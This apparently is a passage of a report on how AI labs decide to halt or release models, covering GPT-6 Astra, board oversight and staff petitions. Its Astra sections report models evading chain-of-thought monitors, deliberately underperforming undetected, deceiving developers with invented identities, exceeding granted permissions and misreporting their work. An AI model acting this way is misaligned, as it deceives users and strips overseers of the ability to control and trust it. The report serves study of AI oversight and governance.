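From the start, the pause allowed work that met the new requirements to continue, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

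By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence of danger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

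In the same post, OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the alarm and two days after announcing the Critical rating.

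OpenAI released Astra in stages. Only a small group of testers initially got the model's advanced hacking abilities, and more defenders were to get access later through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers got a version that refused more requests and had monitors that could halt its work. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. In effect, OpenAI replaced a stop that would affect every customer with many smaller ones, most of which would affect a single task.

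The release also had a weakness that OpenAI had measured and disclosed. One way to catch a misbehaving model is to read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol, because Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

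OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the alignment tests being right, and monitoring is supposed to help when they are wrong. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. The public documents don't show whether anyone at the company had wanted to wait.

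On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute gave more reason for doubt when it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes attacks in which the model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results don't show how it would behave with real targets, though they do show how much a test's findings can depend on who designs it.

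### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The model was supposed to handle harder tasks with less human help. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cited the Journal.

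Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the launch because the new model, though less lazy than its predecessor, "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the task and permissions users had given it, or for telling them what it had done (quoted at greater length in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one for each problem. Having both problems is especially bad because a user who gets a false account of the work may never learn that the model exceeded its permissions.

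Jain also said that a model that persists when it hits an obstacle gets more done, but may do something nobody authorised. OpenAI had to find "the right line" between the two, she said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). Customers would notice the benefit immediately but might not notice the drawback at all. The April 2025 update had the same pattern, but this time OpenAI stopped the release.

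The rules OpenAI adopted after the sycophancy episode may have helped. They listed deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and misreporting one's own work is a form of deception. But OpenAI hasn't publicly credited those rules, and there are simpler explanations. One is that its tests measured the problem this time.

Little is public about how the decision was made. OpenAI has not said whether the chief executive or a designee made it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group gave a recommendation. Jain explained the decision to the press, but that doesn't mean she made it. OpenAI also hasn't published the scores the model needed. It isn't known whether any executive argued for launching, or whether Jain could have stopped the launch if one had.

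The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as 6.1, so it did not lose all the work. Cancelling would have been harder if OpenAI had had no other recent model to sell.

In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal use as well as after release. By then, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff can use them, followed by a period of restricted use before a model becomes widely available as a coding agent. It is unclear how 6.1 did on those tests, or whether staff kept using it after the cancellation.

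| Case | Who had doubts, and on what evidence | What management did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff, about the time for testing | Kept the launch date | Reports of a rushed process |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers, who felt the model was off | Launched | Rollback within days, new launch rules |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | No known objector; high-risk areas not fully reviewed | Delayed | Release in August |
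| Grok image editing, 2025–26 | Safety teams at X, who reportedly foresaw sexual images | Kept the feature | Mass abuse, then restrictions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No known objector; strong hacking ability | Limited access to partners | Safer version in June |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Evaluators, who could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Delayed, added safeguards | Staged release in September |
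| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers, on tests of scope and honesty | Cancelled | Work on safer successors |

In none of these cases are the people who had doubts known to have held a veto.

### Why some warnings worked

A threshold written in advance clearly helped in August 2026. OpenAI had defined Critical hacking ability before Astra existed, so nobody had to argue from scratch about whether the results were alarming enough to act on. The threshold also applied if OpenAI couldn't rule the danger out, so staff could act before they had proof. It made OpenAI slow down, but OpenAI still had a lot of freedom to decide when to start again, because it worked out many of the safeguards while the model was on hold and then judged for itself that they were sufficient.

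A threshold isn't always necessary, either. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require it to. The problems with GPT-6.1 don't match any of the dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has not published the "bar" that Jain mentioned. That bar may have been that a new model should not be less honest than the last.

Whether people had measurable evidence for their concerns explains more of the cases. Favourable numbers outweighed the concerns of testers who felt that GPT-4o was off, whereas the people with doubts about Astra and GPT-6.1 had test results. If labs stop releases only for risks they can measure, a safety team could have more power to stop one over hacking than over biological risks. In *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, the biosecurity specialist James Diggans pointed out that testers can check fairly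 easily whether a model can break into existing systems. Biological research takes longer and has more stages, so it is harder to tell whether releasing a model would lead to harm.

But measuring a problem doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI had measured the fall in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. One difference is that the hacking results had a threshold and the monitoring results apparently did not, so OpenAI could weigh the monitoring results against improvements elsewhere. The two explanations may work best together, with staff agreeing before a test which results would be a reason to stop.

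A recent public incident probably made OpenAI more cautious as well. Fortune (2026) linked the staged release of Astra to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI named that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. By the time it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI had also admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, as Kobie reported. Releasing a model that strayed beyond its permissions would have been unusually embarrassing that month. Without these incidents, the same test scores might have led to a launch with a warning in the system card. The Grok case shows that some companies don't react this way.

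Finally, the executives may already have agreed with the safety team. When Altman announced that Astra's training was complete, he wrote that OpenAI was in a phase where "caution is warranted", according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. In September he and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. A safety team may meet little resistance from such leaders. At xAI, by contrast, the person in charge reportedly disliked the restrictions themselves.

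This explanation is hard to test. Executives make the final decision, so a test has to establish whether the safety team changed their minds. The best evidence that a safety team can do so is that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and dropped that launch after seeing the results. But OpenAI's leaders may have needed little persuading if they wanted to be seen as careful. No public case shows a safety team at one of these labs stopping a release that its chief executive still wanted.

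### The objections nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often safety teams succeed. Labs have reason to announce a stop, because it makes them look responsible, but little reason to announce that they overrode an objection. The complaints about GPT-4o's testing in 2024 became public because employees talked to reporters. OpenAI described the testers' doubts in 2025 only after the update had visibly gone wrong. If an overridden objection concerns a danger that never materialises, or that nobody traces back to the model, outsiders will probably never hear of it.

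The distortion could be large. Suppose safety staff object to 20 launches and stop four of them. All four stops become public, but only two of the 16 failed objections do. From those six cases, an outsider would conclude that two-thirds of objections succeed, when only a fifth do.

Safety teams can also succeed without the public knowing. A team may get a launch date moved before anyone announces it, or persuade product staff to remove a feature. OpenAI may regularly reject early versions of models after testing them before internal use, and the public would never hear about them. Executives may also avoid proposing launches that they expect the safety team to oppose. So the true success rate could be higher or lower than the public cases suggest. Estimating it would take a count of all recorded objections and their outcomes, which neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires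 the company to publish.

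## Can a board stop a release that executives want?

A safety team that can't persuade the chief executive can in principle appeal to the board of directors. Directors choose the chief executive, judge his work and can dismiss him, though they don't run the company themselves. They can also demand information from management and refuse to approve anything that needs their consent. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026 that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss its leader if he isn't advancing its mission. Schizer was a paid witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and charged $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

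None of these powers is well suited to stopping a single launch. Directors can withhold approval only where the rules require it, and at OpenAI and Anthropic an ordinary launch can go ahead without it. Dismissing the chief executive is a drastic step if the aim is to delay a model by a month. Directors would know to demand a report only if they already suspected a problem. They also work part-time, and managers usually decide which test results they see.

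OpenAI's board had this last problem badly. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and the lawsuit produced sworn testimony from former directors and executives about what the board knew in 2022 and 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint review panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, not a board of directors. Microsoft wrote in a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that the two companies had set up the panel's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which a model needed review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff then documented how they had looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. The panel reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and Microsoft separately reviewed the products it built on them.

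Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom for The Verge. Other testimony concerned whether executives respected the panel at all.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated the model. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, confirmed in her deposition that the board dismissed Altman partly because he had failed to disclose the Indian test.

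According to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she gave two more reasons that involved the panel. The first was that Altman had said the panel had approved each of three enhancements to GPT-4. The second was that the directors had seen screenshots suggesting he had falsely said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the panel's review.

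Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a first-hand account of what appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode. She said Altman told her that the lawyers had exempted a new model, but Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel, gave her a different account when she asked him. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she then made sure the model went through the panel. If this was GPT-4 Turbo, the model was reviewed. Musk's lawyer, however, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Schizer said that, on that assumption, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

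The two better-documented episodes ended differently. In India, a deployment began before its review was finished. With the later model, an executive checked a claim and apparently prevented a repeat. The directors had no part in either outcome, and they seem to have learned about both from people other than Altman. They would have learned more from a routine list of every deployment and its review date, sent by the panel itself, than they could by questioning him.

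### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had been complaining about poor information for a year. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Robertson and colleagues reported that Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about it.

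In 2023 the directors tried to add an AI safety expert to the board. They considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, but could not agree on anyone. In her deposition, Toner agreed that Altman had stalled, and recalled that he generally proposed candidates with commercial startup backgrounds. In April Altman suggested that Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner thought this was an excuse to remove a director who had started to oversee the company more actively.

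The information that led to Altman's dismissal came from executives who bypassed him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, wrote a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in an email designed to disappear. He later testified that he had feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked Kwon to confirm her account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and said in 2025 that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

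On 17 November 2023 these four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman. They were not trying to stop a particular model. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner said that year that a pattern of dishonesty had worn away the directors' trust, and that no technological advance had frightened them. The crisis is therefore evidence about a board's power to remove a chief executive, and only indirectly about its power to delay a release.

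Altman's dismissal lasted five days. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how investors and employees put pressure on the board within a day. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees there would be jobs for everyone. The employees told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. Altman and Brockman returned on 22 November. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

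By then Sutskever had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because, he testified, he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". His fear was reasonable because, although the directors legally controlled the company, most of its value lay in people who could leave for a rival with plenty of money and computers. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares in a tender offer. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, estimated during the crisis that paying for all the employees' equity would cost $25 billion to $29 billion, depending on whether Sutskever's shares were included.

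The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Murati had supplied much of their evidence, yet she wanted Altman back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors gave employees almost no specifics, leaving them to weigh a vague accusation against the possible collapse of their company. A fuller explanation might have kept some of them from signing, but it is hard to say how many, because the money and the jobs at Microsoft would still have been reasons to sign.

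Delaying one model would have threatened OpenAI's employees much less than dismissing Altman did, since they would have kept their jobs, their shares and their chief executive. But if a chief executive refuses to carry out a delay, the board's last resort is to dismiss him. Altman's reinstatement showed both him and OpenAI's directors that a dismissal can be reversed.

This testimony has limits because Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, the witnesses were recalling events from years before, and several had fallen out with Altman. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm had found a breakdown of trust but no conduct that required Altman's removal. Zilis, who has close ties to Musk, complained that the firm did not tell the public what had really happened. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).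 The jury ruled on Musk's claims about OpenAI's mission, so its verdict doesn't settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her conclusion about oversight holds even if those doubts were unjustified, because a board that doubts its CEO's word can't supervise releases unless it has another way to find out what is happening.

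### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began to give the board a formal role in its release procedure a month after the crisis. Under its first draft framework, executives would decide on releases and the board could reverse their decisions, as The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported.

In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. The other members were five of the company's technical and policy leaders, including the heads of preparedness and security. So Altman would help recommend safeguards for launches that he or his designee would decide on, and most of the committee's technical experts worked for him.

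That arrangement lasted less than four months. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left after a 90-day review in which the committee recommended independent oversight. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became the committee's chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, a new reasoning model, presumably while Altman was still a member.

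The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for commitments, including one to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations.

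The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Kolter did not get a seat on the company's board, but California's agreement lets him attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had.

It is hard to say what those powers are because published descriptions differ. OpenAI (2025) described them in a February update for the Paris AI summit, and the current Preparedness Framework described them differently two months later. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* went further than either.

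| When | Source | The committee's power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI, on creating the committee | Makes recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, on making it independent | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, for the Paris summit | Can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board can reverse them |
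| November 2025 | Kolter, quoted by O'Brien | Can "request delays" until certain safeguards are in place |
| September 2026 | Jordan News | Has "final authority" over releases |

The differences between these versions would matter in a dispute. If the committee can order a delay by itself, three of its members could in theory hold up a launch that everyone else at OpenAI wanted. If it can only request one, executives could refuse, though few would do so lightly. If it needs the full board, the objectors must persuade colleagues who may not have read the evidence, while a chief executive who has read it argues against them. Most likely, the committee can order a delay and the framework omits this power, but that should be clear before the week of a launch.

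Except perhaps for the last, these versions let OpenAI launch without the committee's consent, so the committee can stop a dangerous launch only if it learns of the danger beforehand. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests. OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives it a second source of information.

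The committee has no public record of stopping a release. In 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. As with safety teams, outsiders can't tell whether the committee never objects or objects and gets its way in private. The committee could settle this by publishing how many releases it has reviewed, how many it has delayed and how often management has resisted, without naming any models.

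GPT-6 Astra was probably the committee's most important case so far, as it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. The committee oversees major releases, so it either cleared Astra or chose not to stop it. Its members may have followed the work closely since the alarm in early August. But if they saw the final evidence only after the rating, they had two days before the release to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for this new level of danger.

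About a week after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated advanced models for the US government. He will attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He kept his government post but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI.

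Christiano was one of the four experts the old board had considered in 2023. He has criticised OpenAI more openly than most directors criticise their companies. Jordan News reported his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. If nobody else has joined or left since 2025, he has one of the committee's five votes.

His appointment should help the committee understand what it is told, but management may still not tell it enough. Suppose a safety team spots the danger in 70% of dangerous releases, management passes half of those warnings on to the directors, and the directors act on 80% of the warnings they hear. The board then stops 28% of dangerous releases. If better directors acted on every warning they heard, it would stop 35%. If the same directors heard every warning and still acted on 80%, it would stop 56%.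 A director like Christiano may raise both the share of warnings that reach the board and the share it acts on, because he knows which tests to ask about and many of the people who run them. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

The committee's independence from Altman is also a matter of degree. Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis, and the employees asked for him by name in their letter. McCauley testified that she had worried whether Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman, whom he had known for a long time. But Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's independence.

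### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to protect its board from the kind of pressure that investors put on OpenAI's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the directors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it added a second protection. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, 2026). The founders lose this control if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, though its terms can be amended.

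Neither gives its holders a direct say over an ordinary launch. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could urge the directors to intervene, and eventually replace those who refused. The new directors could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. This process could stop a pattern of reckless launches but would probably be too slow to stop a single one. The Trust's one written veto applies only if marginal risk analysis plays a major role, and it can also come after the release.

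The founders' share matters even less for a single release, because shareholders vote on matters like mergers and charter changes, not on products. It mainly keeps outside investors from forcing the company to launch faster. If the Trust and the chief executive fell out, Amodei and his co-founders would control most shareholder votes, while the trustees would choose most of the directors. Who would win might depend on how easily the Trust's terms can be amended.

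Even a trust with clear legal authority could face a threat of mass resignations, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Employees can lose money from a delay, while trustees without stock can't, and neither the Trust nor the founders' share stops employees from leaving. Anthropic's founders could probably calm the staff if they supported the trustees' decision. If they opposed it, the Trust would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board was. The Trust is not known to have blocked a release or tried to.

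### What courts expect of directors

Most large AI labs are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have ruled on boards that never heard about dangers in their companies' products. Under the basic rule, from the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Shareholders rarely won such cases until 2019.

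That year the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, whose listeria-contaminated products were followed by three deaths in 2015. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and management had no duty to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports in the years before the deaths, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about them. The court allowed the suit to proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it.

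A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not discuss it regularly, and that management's reports were occasional and mostly about production and the business. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

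Both courts were deciding whether a lawsuit could continue, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Even so, the rulings give a lab's directors a good reason to insist on regular safety reports. A director who never asked about the dangers of a model that could attack computer networks would be in a weak legal position if it later attacked one.

The rulings require much less than a good release process would. They hold directors liable for making no real effort to be informed, but generally not for making a bad decision after reading the reports. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Risk Reports would probably meet the standard even if they never changed a launch. The lawsuits also come after the harm, and the money goes to the company, not to the people who were hurt. Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel still blew out of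 one of the company's new aircraft in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it.

Banks offer broader evidence because many had risk committees before the law required them. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye found that setting up such a committee did not reduce a US bank's risk on average. They argue that this is not a failure, because a bank's committee exists to keep risk at the level that suits the bank, which may not be lower than before.

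Ellul and Yerramilli reached a more favourable result in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Those that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. The score combined the experience and activity of the board's risk committee with the seniority and pay of the bank's chief risk officer, so the result can't be attributed to the committee alone. Banks that were already cautious may also have been more likely to build strong risk departments.

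The two studies are compatible if a committee helps mainly when it has a strong department under it. They may be too optimistic a guide for AI labs. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so a committee that serves their interests has some reason to prevent losses. If a lab's model causes a disaster, most of the victims will not be shareholders, so a committee that accepted as much risk as suited the company would accept too much for everyone else.

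### Should the law require a safety committee?

Fan and Nguyen want to amend corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and would have the committee replace the unusual structures each company invented for itself. A company could not then abolish its committee when it became inconvenient, and a cautious lab would not bear the burden alone.

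One objection to board review is that directors lack the time and expertise for it. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a committee that met quarterly could have missed one of the releases. Few directors can judge whether a test of hacking ability was hard enough. Under pressure, directors are likely to accept the summary they get.

A board's safety committee could work like an audit committee. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the outside auditor, receives employees' complaints about the accounts and can pay for its own advisers. Its members need to know enough to question the auditor, but they don't do the audit themselves. A safety committee with the same rights would take far less of its members' time than one that relied on its own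 reading, and it would not depend on the chief executive for information.

The comparison is limited because auditors have detailed standards and AI testers have few. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. Two honest advisers could disagree about the same model, and the directors would then have to use their own judgement. This is a good reason to include at least one member like Christiano, but it is a weak argument against having a committee, because without one the executives who want to launch would make the judgement.

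A mandatory committee would probably matter least at OpenAI, which already has one, and most at companies with little internal oversight. But those companies may also be able to evade the requirement most easily. A dominant owner can fill a committee with friends, and directors who oppose him may not stay long. A law about startups might also not cover xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

The details of such a law would therefore matter more than the committee's existence. If the law required only a committee, companies could comply by holding an extra meeting, and their directors would gain a defence in court. A law that also gave the committee its own staff and direct access to the safety team, and barred the most dangerous releases until the committee had decided, would address what went wrong at OpenAI in 2023. McCauley drew a broader lesson from that experience, testifying that it is "very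 suboptimal" if everything comes down to one chief executive while the public good is at stake. She thought governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly.

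## Do staff petitions change what a lab does?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board gave in to a petition by the company's employees, but those employees were asking for their chief executive back. Staff who petition against something executives want have succeeded less often. They have to persuade the people who decide, or make it damaging to ignore the petition.

Executives can see from a petition how many employees hold a view and how senior they are. A petition also carries a threat, usually unstated, that some signers will resign or talk to reporters. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher says that staff have never had very direct leverage. According to the researcher, they point out a problem and make a controversial project more difficult until it is no longer worth it.

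A petition adds little evidence about whether a product is dangerous. If a thousand people sign after reading the same news article, executives learn a lot about their staff's values but no facts beyond those in the article. Most petitions also come late, because staff first hear about a contract or launch when the company announces it or someone leaks it.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They asked him to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". The letter eventually drew nearly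 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

Google finished the contract but chose not to renew it. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the letter had asked for, since Google could still do other work for the military. But the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year, according to Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist (Turner, 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

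The Maven petition is the clearest success for a petition at an AI company. It helped that the contract was due for renewal, so Google could reconsider and withdraw fairly quietly. A lab can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. The petition also changed only who did the work, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, nearly seven years after making it. Employees had won the policy through their petition, but not a right to be consulted about changing it. Google had also made another protest like the one over Project Maven harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over the project said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

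### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid campaigned against the company selling its Azure cloud services to Israel's military. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two members who had organised an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*). In May 2025, after months of protest, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

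On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a formal review by an outside law firm (Microsoft, 2025). That month, protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, and some held a sit-in at president Brad Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four more employees over on-site protests (The Times of Israel, *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*).

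In September, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments, but he did not mention the protests.

The timing suggests that the press report mattered more. Long-running staff protests had not led the company to withdraw anything, while the article led to a review within days. The article also supplied specific evidence, and Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited customers from using its technology for mass surveillance, so executives had a rule to apply. But Smith's silence about the protesters is weak evidence that they had no effect, because crediting them would have encouraged more sit-ins. He did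 acknowledge that many employees cared about the subject, and the protests may have made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the story.

Microsoft went further in June 2026, when it tightened its human rights checks on security customers and added channels for employees to report concerns, according to אדלסון (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*. But in August the campaign's organisers called on the company to cut its remaining ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

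### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse the same terms, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

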